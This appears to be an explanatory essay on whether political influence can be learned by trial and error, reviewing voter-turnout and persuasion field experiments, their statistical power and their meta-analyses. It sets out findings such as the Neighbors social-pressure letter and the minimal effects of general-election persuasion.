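# Persuasion and election campaigning as fields where influence can be learned by trial and error

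## What counts as a real trial, and how much does one teach?

Political persuasion is the effort to change what people believe about politics, whom they support, or whether they vote. Election campaigns use letters, phone calls, door-to-door visits, television advertising and social media messages. Since the late 1990s, political scientists have tested these methods in experiments, sending a message to some people but not others and comparing what the two groups do. Technology companies run far more tests of this kind.

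These experiments bear on whether people or AI systems could learn political influence quickly through practice. Computer programs became better than any human at chess and Go by playing millions of games, mostly against themselves. The rules never changed, every game had an indisputable result, and a program that lost could start again at once. Wars and coups are too rare for this kind of practice. Persuasion seems better suited to it, because a large campaign contacts millions of voters, and each contact is in some sense a trial whose result somebody could record. Whether people or AI systems could learn quickly from those contacts depends on what counts as a trial and how much can be learned from each one.

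### One letter and two groups

A campaign in a city with about 80,000 registered voters might want to know whether a letter about the coming election gets more people to vote. Its staff could write to everybody and watch turnout, but turnout also changes for other reasons. Gerber and Green (2014), in *Field Experiments on Voter Mobilization*, describe the American election of 1924, when two million Boy Scouts, among others, reminded citizens of their duty to vote. Turnout rose in some states, but Harold Gosnell, the political scientist who ran the earliest field studies of voter mobilization, admitted that nobody knew how much of the rise, if any, came from the drive.

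Comparing people who got a letter with people who did not is a poor test of the letter's effect if the campaign chose the recipients, a problem statisticians call selection bias. Campaigns tend to write to people who vote regularly, and those people would have turned out at a higher rate even without a letter.

A randomised experiment removes it by letting chance decide who gets the letter. The staff send the letter to 39,200 people drawn at random and nothing to another 39,200. The two groups differ beforehand only by chance, so if the later gap in turnout is too big for chance to explain, the letter caused it. After the election the staff look up each name in the official register, which in the United States records who voted but not for whom. Suppose turnout was 50.5% among those who got the letter and 50.0% among the rest. The gap is 0.5 percentage points (pp). Advertisers usually quote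 the relative change, which they call the lift and which here is 1%.

A trial is one attempt to influence people, with a result that somebody observes and can use to guide the next attempt. Sending a letter to everyone in a city and then winning the election is a trial in this loose sense, but a poor one, because the campaign's staff cannot separate the letter's effect from everything else that happened that autumn. In a real trial, the staff choose at random who gets the letter, so they can estimate its effect by comparing the people who received it with those who did not.

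Suppose the campaign sends volunteers to the door instead of letters, only a quarter of the people on the list answer, and turnout across the whole list is again 0.5 pp higher than in the comparison group. That 0.5 pp is the intent-to-treat effect, the average over everyone the campaign meant to contact. If a knock that nobody answers changes nothing, the whole gain must come from the quarter who answered, so the effect on them is 0.5 divided by 0.25, or 2 pp. The literature calls this the complier average causal effect. The staff can't estimate it by comparing the people who answered with the people they never visited. Gerber and Green note that in studies of phone calls, people who are hard to reach are often much less likely to vote in the first place.

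The letter test is a field experiment, because it takes place among people going about their ordinary lives. A campaign that cannot wait for election day might run a survey experiment, in which it recruits a few thousand respondents, shows the letter to a random half and asks everyone a few minutes later whether they plan to vote. Or it might run an A/B test, in which it puts two versions of the appeal on its website, shows each visitor one of them at random and counts clicks. *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing* (Zhou, Lu and Shallah, 2023) describes A/B tests as the technology industry's standard way of judging new products and features. Stated intentions and clicks are proxy measures, which are easy to observe and stand in for the vote that the campaign cares about. When many experiments address the same question, a researcher can combine their results statistically in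 a meta-analysis.

### What learning by trial needs

Psychologists have studied the related question of when experience produces skill and when it produces only confidence. Daniel Kahneman had long documented errors of judgement, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals whose quick decisions were impressively good. They set out to explore their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives two conditions for real skill. The environment must be regular enough that the same cues or actions tend to lead to the same outcomes, and the learner must have enough practice in it, with rapid and unequivocal feedback. Nurses in intensive care for newborns meet both conditions, and some can spot an infection before a blood test can detect it. People who pick individual stocks or make long-term political forecasts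 do not meet the first.

An environment can be regular in this sense and still involve a lot of luck. Kahneman and Klein count poker as regular because good play raises the odds of winning, even though it doesn't guarantee any hand, and they count warfare as regular too. On their account, then, a general's main problem is that nobody gets to fight enough wars to learn the patterns.

A campaign strategist makes hundreds of choices over a year or more and then receives one result, which also reflects the economy, the opponent and the news. Kahneman and Klein describe the feedback that financial professionals and intelligence analysts get on their long-range judgements as delayed, sparse and ambiguous, and so is hers. Some strategists will win several races in a row by luck alone and sincerely believe they know why they won.

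Their argument concerns human intuition, and part of it does not apply to machines. Statistical methods can pick out regularities too weak for a person, such as a campaign strategist, to notice, and then apply them consistently. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons between expert judgement and mechanical prediction, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. The mechanical method did better in about half, the experts did better in eight, and the rest showed no difference. But Kahneman and Klein also list what an algorithm needs to learn such regularities, including a reliable and measurable outcome, a large body of similar cases, and conditions that will not soon change.

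Robin Hogarth, another psychologist of judgement, told an anecdote about an early twentieth-century New York doctor who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before the symptoms showed. The doctor felt patients' tongues with unwashed hands, and so gave them the disease he predicted. His feedback was plentiful and quick, but it taught him something false. Hogarth called such settings "wicked" learning environments, in contrast to "kind" ones, where accurate feedback links outcomes to the actions that produced them. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) later made the distinction more exact in *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments*, which compares the setting where a person learns with the setting where she applies the lesson. The environment is kind if the two match, apart from random noise, and wicked if they differ systematically.

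Campaigns can go wrong in most of the ways Hogarth and colleagues list. A consultant who studies only winning campaigns can't tell how many losing ones used the same tactics. Staff who write to regular voters and then see them vote are in a similar position to the typhoid doctor. A letter that raised turnout in a quiet municipal election may do nothing in a presidential one, where the people it mobilised are already voting. An appeal that draws clicks may have no effect on votes. Randomising who gets a letter solves the problem with writing to regular voters, but not the mismatch between municipal and presidential elections or between clicks and votes. Hogarth and colleagues warn that larger samples might not help either when the mismatch is systematic.

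They also describe the "hot stove" effect, which matters when results are noisy. Someone who gets one bad result from an option avoids it afterwards, and so never discovers that the result was bad luck. A campaign makes this mistake when it drops a good letter after one disappointing test.

Together, these accounts give four requirements for learning by trial. The learner needs many attempts, quick results, a measure of the goal itself or something that tracks it closely, and lessons that still hold the next time. Chess meets all four, but campaign tests meet some and miss others. The field experiment with the letter measures voting itself, but its result arrives once, after the election, when the campaign can no longer use it. A test of clicks gives results within days and can be run again the next week, but it doesn't measure votes. Survey experiments fall in between, with quick results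 about opinions and intentions that may fade before people vote.

### How many people one trial takes

Even a trial that measures the right thing may reveal very little, because the effect is small compared with the noise.

Each person in the letter experiment either votes or stays at home. If a share p of the electorate votes, turnout in a random group of n people will typically differ from p by about √(p(1−p)/n), by chance. Both groups have this error, so the measured difference between them has a larger typical error of √(2p(1−p)/n), which statisticians call the standard error.

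By convention the staff credit the letter only if the gap they observe exceeds 1.96 standard errors. A letter with no effect at all would produce a gap that large, in one direction or the other, just 5% of the time. They also want a good chance of noticing a letter that does work. For an 80% chance, the true effect has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the bar. The true effect must therefore equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, and solving for n gives the number of people needed in each group:

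n ≈ 2(1.96 + 0.84)² p(1−p) / δ²

Here δ is the true difference the experiment should be able to detect, written as a proportion, so 1 pp is 0.01. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is p(1−p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as the outcome becomes very rare or very common. Strictly, p is the average of the two groups' rates, as Zhou and colleagues define it. Since 2 × 2.8² is about 16, practitioners often remember the formula as 16 times the variance divided by the square of the effect.

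| Outcome | Rate without the message | Difference to detect | Needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 50% | 5 pp | 1,570 people |
| Voting | 50% | 1 pp | 39,200 people |
| Voting | 50% | 0.3 pp | 436,000 people |
| Voting | 50% | 0.1 pp | 3.9 million people |
| Clicking | 1% | 0.067 pp | 357,000 views |

Because δ is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people, and detecting one a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many. Gerber and Green report that each mailing raised turnout by about half a percentage point in New Haven in 1998. To detect that reliably at 50% turnout, a campaign needs about 157,000 people in each group, and the city in the example doesn't have enough people for that.

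So the staff who found 50.5% against 50.0% have learned less than it seemed. With 39,200 people per group, the standard error is 0.36 pp, and a letter with no effect would produce a gap of at least 0.5 pp in either direction in about one experiment out of six. The result favours the letter but doesn't establish that it works. Even if the true effect were exactly half a point, an experiment of this size would reach conventional statistical significance less than a third of the time.

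Smaller experiments are less reliable, and their significant results are misleading. Suppose a campaign tests the same letter, with the same true effect of half a percentage point, on groups of 1,570 people each. The gap between the groups must be at least 3.5 points, seven times the true effect, to be statistically significant. About 6% of such experiments will produce a gap that large, and in roughly a fifth of those it will point the wrong way. A campaign that acts only on its significant results will greatly overestimate the size of the few effects it finds.

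It could ignore the bar and adopt whatever did better, which is reasonable when a letter costs little. It would make the right choice 61% of the time with 1,570 per group, compared with 50% for a coin toss, and about 92% of the time with 39,200 per group. A patient learner can therefore make progress by pooling weak trials, provided that the effect stays the same from one trial to the next. But each weak trial does not give a clear answer by itself, as a game of chess does.

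Small samples have also produced exaggerated results in commercial testing. One published experiment, based on 919 visits, reported that giving web buttons rounded corners instead of square ones raised the click rate by 55%, from 7.19% to 11.18%. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, repeated the comparison on three websites with between 1.9 and 2.9 million users each and found lifts of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none statistically significant by the usual standard. They calculate that detecting even a 2% lift from a click rate of 7.19% requires 516,325 users per version. With 919 visits, the original experiment could not have found a significant lift smaller than roughly 50%.

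The last row of the table shows why platforms are nonetheless much better placed than campaigns. A rise in the click rate from 1% to 1.067% is a gain of only 0.067 pp. Detecting it takes 357,000 views per version, while detecting a gain of the same size in turnout, at around 50%, would take 8.7 million people per group. The difference comes entirely from the variance, p(1−p), which is about 0.01 for clicks and 0.25 for turnout. Views are also easy to get in large numbers. One of the button experiments had 2.9 million users in six weeks from the website of a single theme park, SeaWorld Orlando. Microsoft alone now runs 100,000 A/B tests a year, according to Kohavi and colleagues.

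Still, a rise from 1% to 1.067% is a 6.7% lift, which is larger than usual. Kohavi and his co-authors, who have reviewed thousands of tests at large companies, put the usual lift from a website change at under 1%. Detecting a 1% lift on a 1% click rate takes about 15.6 million views per version. Almost no one but large platforms can run a test that size, and even they can do so only for the questions they care about most.

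### People, experiments and elections

The formula assumes that each observation is independent of the others. When they aren't, a very large count can overstate how much a trial teaches. Five visits to a website by the same person resemble one another because that person has settled habits. Zhou and colleagues work through a small example in which the standard formula calls for 1,440 visits per version. Once they allow for repeat visitors, the requirement is 949 users, who would make nearly 4,000 visits between them. In one of their tests on real traffic, a planned run of one week turned into four weeks.

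The same thing happens at a larger scale, because everyone in a campaign's experiment lives through the same election. A dull race or an unusually popular candidate affects the result for all of them at once.

Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, worked out the consequences for people who predict elections. A forecaster who calls fifty states seems to offer fifty tests of skill every four years. But the misses go together, since whatever throws off the polls in one state is likely to throw them off in the next. If N is the number of contests in each election, T the number of elections, σ² the variance of a single right-or-wrong call and ρ the correlation between calls in the same election, then the variance of the forecaster's measured accuracy is

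σ²(1−ρ)/(N×T) + σ²ρ/T

Forecasting more contests in the same election shrinks the first term, the error specific to each contest, towards zero. Only forecasting more elections reduces the second term, the error that contests in the same election share. If those contests' errors have a correlation of just 0.1, one election cannot provide more information than ten independent contests, however many states, counties or precincts the forecaster calls.

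Telling skill from luck takes a very long time if the only evidence is who won each election. A forecaster who is right 75% of the time needs 24 presidential elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of a better record than someone tossing a coin. One who is right 55% of the time needs 559 elections. The same arithmetic applies to a strategist whose talent raises the odds of winning an even race from 50% to 55%, though such a talent would be valuable.

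Gelman (2024), in *Why Are We Making Probabilistic Election Forecasts?*, disputes the timescale. He objects that Grimmer and his colleagues throw away most of the evidence when they reduce each election to a winner, because forecasters predict margins, which are far more informative. He adds that nobody who looked at the fundamentals in 1984 would have called that race a toss-up. Berry (2024), in *It Is Possible to Evaluate Presidential Forecasts in Less than Millennia*, likewise argues that other statistical methods can evaluate forecasts in reasonable time. Gelman seems to be right about the coin-tosser, but he agrees that there are too few elections to rank one sensible forecast above another. A campaign's problem is closer to that one, since it has to choose among sensible strategies. Recording the margin helps a campaign too, but hundreds of decisions contribute to that single number.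 To find out what one letter added, the staff still have to run an experiment inside the election.

Trials can therefore be counted as people, experiments or elections, and the counts can differ by factors of millions. The letter test involved 78,400 people, one experiment and one election. Including more people would give a more precise estimate of that letter's effect in that city. More experiments, with other letters in other cities, would begin to show which letters work best and where, even if they all ran on the same day. Only further elections can show whether the findings hold over time. Suppose the letter's true effect varies between elections with a standard deviation of 0.5 pp. A test with 500,000 people in each group would estimate this November's effect to within 0.2 pp, but the effect at the next election would still typically differ from it by about 0.7 pp. Sending another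 million letters this year would not reduce that difference.

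## What have experiments on voter turnout taught campaigns?

Turnout is better suited to learning by trial and error than almost anything else a campaign tries to change. Official registers in several countries record who voted, so staff can look people up instead of asking them. *Is Door-to-Door Canvassing Effective in Europe?* (2016) uses turnout records for 4.36 million Danes, about 99% of those eligible to vote in the 2013 municipal elections.

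Surveys are a much worse guide to turnout than the voter register. People exaggerate how often they vote, and Gerber and Green point to evidence that those who misreport having voted also tend to misreport contact with a campaign. A researcher who relied on both answers, instead of checking turnout in the register, could conclude that campaign contact raises turnout even if it had no effect.

If campaigns can learn political influence through practice anywhere, they should be able to learn it when turning out voters. Political scientists ran the first experiments on turnout a century ago, but hardly anyone repeated them for most of the time since.

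### From Chicago to New Haven

Gosnell, who could not say what the great turnout drive of 1924 had achieved, ran his own tests in Chicago. He paired similar streets, mailed reminders to vote to one street in each pair before that year's presidential election and the 1925 mayoral election, and then checked the voting records. Nobody now knows how he chose which street in each pair got the reminders, so his study may not have been a randomised experiment. Three decades later, Samuel Eldersveld randomly assigned households in Ann Arbor, Michigan, to receive mail, phone calls or visits. Few scholars cited either man's work. According to Gerber and Green, no major political science journal published a field experiment on any subject during the 1990s.

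The few turnout experiments from before 1998 suggested that campaigns had very large effects. Short phone calls seemed to raise turnout by 10 or even 20 percentage points. For comparison, American turnout drops by about 10 points between a presidential election and a midterm. In one study, psychologists asked some of 60 Ohio State undergraduates to predict whether they would vote the next day, and reported that this raised turnout by more than 20 points. A study of 60 people can hardly detect a smaller effect. Several early researchers also biased their results by excluding people they failed to reach or counting them in the comparison group.

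Gerber and Green (2000), in *The Effects of Canvassing, Telephone Calls, and Direct Mail on Voter Turnout*, reported the experiment that revived field experiments on turnout. Before the November 1998 election, they randomly chose which of about 30,000 registered voters in New Haven, Connecticut, would get a visit, a phone call or up to three mailings. All the messages were nonpartisan. Some callers appealed to civic duty, others to neighbourhood solidarity or the chance of a close result. A conversation at the door raised turnout by about 8 percentage points among the people reached, while each mailing added half a point. The phone calls had no effect, whichever appeal the callers used.

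A result from one election in one city could easily have been a fluke, so researchers repeated the tests elsewhere. In 2001 a team tested canvassing in six cities, including Bridgeport and St Paul, and found that it again raised turnout, by an average of 7.1 percentage points among the people reached (standard error 2.2 points). The differences between cities were no larger than chance would produce.

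Phone calls proved harder to understand. In 2002 Gerber and Green had commercial phone banks call 60,000 people in Iowa and Michigan, with more than a million others for comparison. The calls produced roughly one extra vote for every 280 conversations. In other large tests, ordinary commercial calls produced anywhere from one vote per 55 conversations to one per 500. David Nickerson, another political scientist, evaluated a 2002 campaign that paid a phone bank extra to talk in a chatty, unhurried way. Its calls in the final week produced one vote for every 20 people reached. The timing, the repeated calls or the friendly manner might have explained this result, and it took years of further experiments to separate their effects.

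In an experiment during the 2008 presidential election, turnout rose when callers rang back people who had said they would vote and asked whether they could still count on them. Another large experiment in 2010, twelve years after the New Haven calls, found no such effect. The same year, two other researchers gave one chatty script to four phone banks, each of which called more than 100,000 voters. The two lower-quality firms raised turnout by only 0.2 percentage points among the people they spoke to, which suggests that a good script does little when callers rush through it.

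### A letter about the neighbours

Most of the early experiments that compared different wordings found little difference between them. In *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout*, Gerber, Green and Larimer (2008) tested more drastic messages on a sample of 180,002 Michigan households before the August 2006 primary, a quiet contest in which 17.7% of the state's registered voters took part. They sent each of four letters to about 20,000 households and nothing to the remaining 99,999. All four letters told people to do their civic duty and vote, and three of them added social pressure.

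| Letter | What it added to the appeal to civic duty | Turnout | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 29.7% | |
| Civic Duty | Nothing | 31.5% | 1.8 pp |
| Hawthorne | Notice that researchers would check public records to see who voted | 32.2% | 2.5 pp |
| Self | The household's own voting record, with a promise of an update after the election | 34.5% | 4.9 pp |
| Neighbors | The voting records of the household and its neighbours, with the same promise | 37.8% | 8.1 pp |

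No earlier experiment with mail had come close to the last figure, even with nine mailings per person. Green had expected the Neighbors letter to raise turnout by about 2.5 percentage points, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Keeping up with the Joneses at the polls*. At 30 cents a letter, each additional vote cost $1.93, compared with around $20 per additional vote for a typical canvassing drive and $35 or more for a phone bank.

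The effect was also broad. *The Reach of Treatment Effects* (2026) reanalyzes the same data, averaging turnout by household, and finds a gain of 8.48 percentage points. It then orders the households by their members' average age and rules out, with 95% confidence, any unbroken stretch of more than 3.6% of the sample in which the letter had no effect.

The Neighbors letter is probably the biggest discovery in this literature. Gerber and colleagues took the idea from policies that had publicised the names of non-voters, such as Italy's former practice of posting them outside the town hall, rather than from refining an existing letter. Campaigns would not have found it by spending years comparing one polite appeal with another. What people learn by trial depends on which options they think to try, and in this case the new option came from history and social psychology.

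People who received the Neighbors letter were still more likely to vote in November 2006 and in two 2008 primaries, but not in the November 2008 presidential election, according to *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout in the United States*, a summary from J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised experiments. Their memory of the letter may have faded, or the excitement of that election may have outweighed its effect.

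Many recipients also called the number on the letter and demanded to be taken off the mailing list. Researchers can put up with angry calls, but a candidate who signs such a letter might lose supporters. The voter register would not show this loss, because it records only who voted, not whom they voted for.

### What 240 experiments add up to

By 2019 Green and Gerber had collected the results of hundreds of turnout experiments for their book *Get Out the Vote*. Researchers prefer to run these experiments in quiet elections, where effects tend to be larger and a test therefore needs fewer people, so the results may not apply to the big elections that campaigns mostly want to win. Hogarth calls a setting "wicked" when, as here, the conditions people learn from differ from those where they use the lessons.

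In *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience*, Mann and Haenschen sorted 240 of the American experiments from the book by type of election. They counted general elections in even-numbered years, when voters choose the House of Representatives, as high-interest, and all others, including primaries and local elections, as low-interest. Numbers of experiments are in brackets.

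| Method | Whose turnout the effect describes | Low-interest elections | High-interest elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canvassing | Those reached | 4.58 pp (32) | 3.05 pp (24) |
| Calls by volunteers | Those reached | 3.62 pp (12) | 2.28 pp (20) |
| Calls by paid staff | Those reached | 1.66 pp (8) | 0.74 pp (14) |
| Social-pressure mail | Everyone assigned | 2.45 pp (15) | 1.38 pp (5) |
| Ordinary mail | Everyone assigned | 0.46 pp (47) | 0.28 pp (38) |
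| Text messages to strangers | Everyone assigned | 0.58 pp (6) | 0.22 pp (4) |

All six methods do worse at raising turnout in high-interest elections. For most of them, chance alone could explain the difference. The 95% interval for canvassing, for example, runs from 2.97 to 6.18 percentage points in low-interest elections and from 1.20 to 4.90 in high-interest ones. But all six differences are unlikely to point the same way by chance, and there are good reasons to expect smaller effects in high-interest elections. People who stay home even in a big election are hard to interest in politics, and several other groups may already have contacted them, in which case the experiment measures only the effect of an additional contact.

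The first three rows look much better than the rest because they describe only the people reached. Suppose a campaign has a list of 100,000 voters before a midterm election. Canvassers usually reach 25% to 30% of the people on a list, and reaching 25% would mean 25,000 conversations. If each conversation raised a person's chance of voting by 3.05 pp, the canvassers would add about 760 votes, or 0.76 pp across the whole list. Social-pressure mail to the whole list would add 1,380 votes, and canvassers would have to reach more than 45% of the list to match it. Volunteer callers can expect to reach 10% to 12% of the list, which would add about 250 votes. Ordinary mail would add 280.

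Many of the canvassing and phone experiments are old, and Mann and Haenschen warn that people have since become harder to reach at the door and by phone. An effect measured in 2002 might still hold for each conversation, but a campaign might now gain far fewer votes per name on its list because it reaches fewer of those people.

Even among elections of the same type, the averages are only a rough guide. Sampling error does not explain an estimated 49% and 60% of the variation between experiments in the two groups of canvassing experiments, and 76% to 95% in the various groups of mail experiments. So a campaign that sends ordinary letters in a midterm should not count on the average of 0.28 pp. Its true effect could easily be double that or close to nothing, depending on the place, timing, recipients and letter.

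The estimated effect also depends on how researchers sort elections. Gerber and Green grouped canvassing experiments by turnout in the comparison group, and found that the effect shrank as turnout rose until they could no longer distinguish it from zero. Mann and Haenschen's estimate of 3.05 percentage points for high-interest elections looks more encouraging, but that category includes both quiet midterms in safe states and presidential races in battleground states.

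### Canvassing in Europe

Some European parties have adopted American methods because of these results. The Danish Social Democrats relied heavily on canvassing in the 2011 general election, after their strategists had volunteered for Barack Obama. *Is Door-to-Door Canvassing Effective in Europe?* combines experiments from five European countries and estimates an average turnout gain of 0.78 percentage points (pp) among those reached, with a 95% interval from −0.16 to 1.71 pp. The comparable American figure is 2.50 pp, with an interval from 1.77 to 3.22 pp.

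The European experiments are few, and most are small. In one of the two Danish trials, volunteers visited a random selection of 3,402 households in Copenhagen before the 2013 municipal elections. Turnout among the people assigned to a visit was 0.8 percentage points lower than in the comparison group. Because volunteers contacted only 36% of the households, this implies an effect of −2.1 points on the people reached, with a standard error of 4.6 points. That estimate is too imprecise to show whether the visits raised or lowered turnout. The pooled estimate is more precise, but it depends heavily on a few large studies.

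The European experiments show practically no relation between turnout and the size of the effect, so a campaign can't simply adjust the American figures for Europe's higher turnout. The difference may instead arise because voters who rarely see a canvasser find the visit intrusive, or because doorstep conversations work better in a system built around individual candidates. Nobody has tested these explanations properly. A European party can't know how much of the American experience applies to it without running more experiments at home.

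### Millions of voters

The largest turnout experiment took place on Facebook during the 2010 American congressional elections and involved 61 million users. Facebook showed a message encouraging people to vote, and the researchers found that it increased real-world voting. Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election and again found a significant increase, even though people were by then also hearing from many other campaigns.

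The effects were small, and paid advertising has a weaker record than Facebook's own message. *Null Effects of Social Media Ads on Voter Registration* (2023) reviews the research on turnout and finds that most of the advertising experiments detected no effect. Its own three experiments also failed to increase registration, even though registering online often takes less than five minutes.

Critics of such experiments reasonably complained that they tested tiny doses. One pollster compared them to feeding someone a single potato chip and then checking for changes in health. Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023) studied a much larger dose in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment shows how digital advertising affects voter turnout*. Acronym, a left-leaning American organisation, spent $8.9 million over eight months in 2020 on social media advertisements against Donald Trump and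 for Joe Biden. It aimed them at voters in five battleground states whom its models rated as persuadable and who followed politics less closely than most. Acronym withheld the advertisements from a randomly chosen comparison group of 287,735 people. The 1,711,547 people in the treatment group saw an average of 754 advertisements each.

Their turnout was 0.06 pp lower than in the comparison group, with a 95% interval from −0.30 to 0.17 pp. The advertisements were meant to change minds and may have encouraged some people to vote while discouraging others. Aggarwal and colleagues found signs of this, with turnout rising by 0.4 pp among people who leaned towards Biden and falling by 0.3 pp among those who leaned towards Trump. The difference between the groups narrowly passes the usual test of significance (p = 0.036). The researchers had planned to compare voters by party registration, but found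 that it was missing for 72% of the sample and used modelled support for Trump instead. That was a sensible substitute, but it makes a marginal result less convincing.

*Errata for A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, which leaves the paper's conclusions unchanged, puts the spending at $4.46 per voter. If the 0.4 pp effect is real, each additional vote from a Biden leaner cost about $1,100, nearly 600 times as much as one from the Neighbors letter in Michigan. The comparison is a little unfair, because Acronym was trying to win votes as well as raise turnout. It was also advertising in the most contested states of a presidential election, although those are the places where campaigns spend heavily.

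Even with two million voters, this experiment had a standard error of 0.12 percentage points, so it could reliably detect only average effects of about a third of a point or more, which is roughly the effect of an ordinary letter.

### How much has accumulated

Experiments have taught campaigns some solid lessons about turnout. A conversation at the door raises turnout more than an ordinary letter does, at least in the United States, and pressure from neighbours raises it several times more than a plain reminder. Callers who take their time usually do better than those who rush. The experiments also corrected a serious overestimate in studies from before 1998, which implied that a short phone call would raise turnout by 10 percentage points or more.

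Researchers are still getting new results from old trials. *Finite Population Inference for Factorial Designs and Panel Experiments with Imperfect Compliance* (2026) re-examines data on 26,974 people from an experiment by Nickerson, in which young voters received calls from volunteers, from a professional phone bank, from both or from neither before the 2004 presidential election. Both kinds of call raised turnout, with diminishing returns when one followed the other. Researchers are also running new field experiments, some of which address questions that can't be answered from the register. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) reports a field experiment during the 2024 elections that examined which party people supported, and so relied on what they said in surveys.

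This learning has been slow. The 240 experiments took about two decades to accumulate after the New Haven study, and several of the categories that campaigns care about still have fewer than ten. Running tests in more places at once would help, and the United States holds primaries and local elections often enough to allow it. A campaign could learn a lot from these about which letter works better, provided that the ranking carries over to bigger elections, but it would still have to guess how much smaller the effects would be there.

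Presidential elections are the hardest to learn from, partly because they happen only every four years. Only 40 of the 240 experiments took place in presidential election years. Sixteen of those tested ordinary mail, eight tested canvassing, and one each tested social-pressure mail and automated calls. The average effect of ordinary mail was 0.05 pp, with an interval from −0.24 to 0.33 pp. If the true effect is 0.05 pp, then by the sample-size formula an experiment would need nearly 16 million people in each group to detect it reliably.

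The public record also leaves out some of what campaigns have tried. Journals tend to reject studies without a clear effect. Political organisations keep their successful methods from competitors and don't want to advertise their failures, and Green and Gerber could not persuade all of them to share. *Mobilization Effects Using Mail* mentions a study, still unpublished at the time, that sent a new social-pressure letter to people from the 2006 experiment just before the 2008 presidential election. The letter did not have the hoped-for effect. Missing failures would make the published averages too high, while missing successes would make them too low, and Mann and Haenschen say nobody can tell which effect is larger. A large organisation with its own archive of experiments may know considerably more than has been published, but each organisation that keeps its results private also forces the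 others to repeat its mistakes.

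## How much do campaign messages change votes?

Getting a supporter to the polls adds one vote to a campaign's margin. Winning over someone who would have voted for the opponent adds two, because the opponent also loses a vote, as the political scientists Kalla and Broockman (2017) point out in *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters About Candidates and Ballot Measures*. A campaign may also run out of supporters to mobilise, and then it can win only by changing minds. But persuasion is much harder than turnout to learn by trial and error, because its effects are usually smaller and the ballot is secret, so nobody can look up how a person voted.

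### Measuring a secret vote

Researchers can measure how people voted with surveys or with the vote totals that officials publish for each precinct, the small area served by one polling place.

Precinct totals record real votes, but an experiment that relies on them has to randomise whole precincts, and each precinct provides only one data point, however many people live there. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) tested digital advertisements this way. The advertisements were shown more than 1.1 million times, and their estimated effect on the Democratic vote share was small. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US election*, convert that estimate to −0.4 votes per thousand showings, with a standard error of 8. The estimate is therefore consistent with anything from a loss of 16 votes per thousand showings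 to a gain of 15.

Surveys can link a message to the answers of the person who received it, but many people don't answer surveys, and most people on a canvassing list never open the door. In one Pennsylvania experiment, support for two candidates for the state legislature was 6 points lower among people on the canvassers' list than in the comparison group. The *Online Appendix for The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* assumes that the canvassers reached 20% of the list. Dividing by 0.2 gives an effect of −30 points on the people reached, with a 95% interval from −60 to just above zero. It is hard to believe that doorstep conversations lowered support that much, and dividing by a low contact rate magnifies the noise as much as the effect.

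In their own experiments, Kalla and Broockman avoided this problem with a placebo. Working America, a labour organisation, recruited voters by mail to answer online surveys on many subjects. Its canvassers visited the voters who had signed up, checked who was at the door, and only then began either a persuasive or a placebo script. The follow-up surveys went to everyone who had opened the door. Since both groups consisted of people who open the door to canvassers, the researchers could compare them directly.

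### Forty-nine field experiments

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined nine of their own studies with 40 earlier ones, which had tested mail, phone calls, canvassing and some advertising. The earlier studies gave these averages:

| Election and timing | Average gain for the campaign's side | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
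| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 pp | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 pp | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 pp | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary | 4.51 pp | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 pp | 1.44 to 5.03 |

The best estimate is that a campaign persuades about one in 800 of the people it contacts in the last two months before a general election. Kalla and Broockman's most optimistic estimate is one in 175. The average effect was −0.02 percentage points in the experiments that used precinct vote totals rather than survey answers.

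The earlier studies of visits and phone calls were few and very imprecise. The new studies added about ten times as much statistical evidence. With them included, visits and calls in the last two months gained an average of 0.58 percentage points, with an interval from −0.50 to 1.66. Kalla and Broockman conclude that the best estimate for general elections is zero. That is a reasonable summary, but an effect at the top of the interval would mean one extra supporter for every 60 conversations, which many campaigns would want.

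Poor canvassing doesn't explain the result, because the same organisation raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor and raised turnout by nearly 2 points in North Carolina in 2016. Kalla and Broockman think the party label explains the difference. By November most voters have heard the main arguments, and they can use the label to decide which candidate they prefer. In a primary all the candidates belong to the same party, and a ballot measure, on which people vote directly, has no party label.

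The ballot-measure results support this explanation well. The evidence from primaries is weaker than Kalla and Broockman suggest when they call the effects clear and significant. Their interval includes zero, and the three largest estimates all come from a single race for county commissioner.

### Learning whom to persuade

A few campaigns did seem to change votes close to a general election. Before the 2008 Senate election in Oregon, an abortion-rights group used a survey to find voters who shared its views. It then wrote only to those voters, explaining that the Republican senator did not consistently agree with them. The letters moved the vote by an estimated 3.9 percentage points. Few campaigns could copy this, because most voters don't answer surveys and few senators disagree so much with their own supporters on such a familiar issue.

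Working America used experiments to choose which voters to canvass. In North Carolina in 2016, its canvassers left flyers attacking the Republican governor for supporting a law that barred transgender people from using bathrooms that matched their gender. Black voters appeared to respond well to the flyers and white voters badly, which the organisation had not foreseen, so it removed many white voters from its lists for the rest of the campaign. It also changed its targets in Ohio after an experiment, and the later estimate of its effect on the presidential race there was a gain of 2.75 percentage points.

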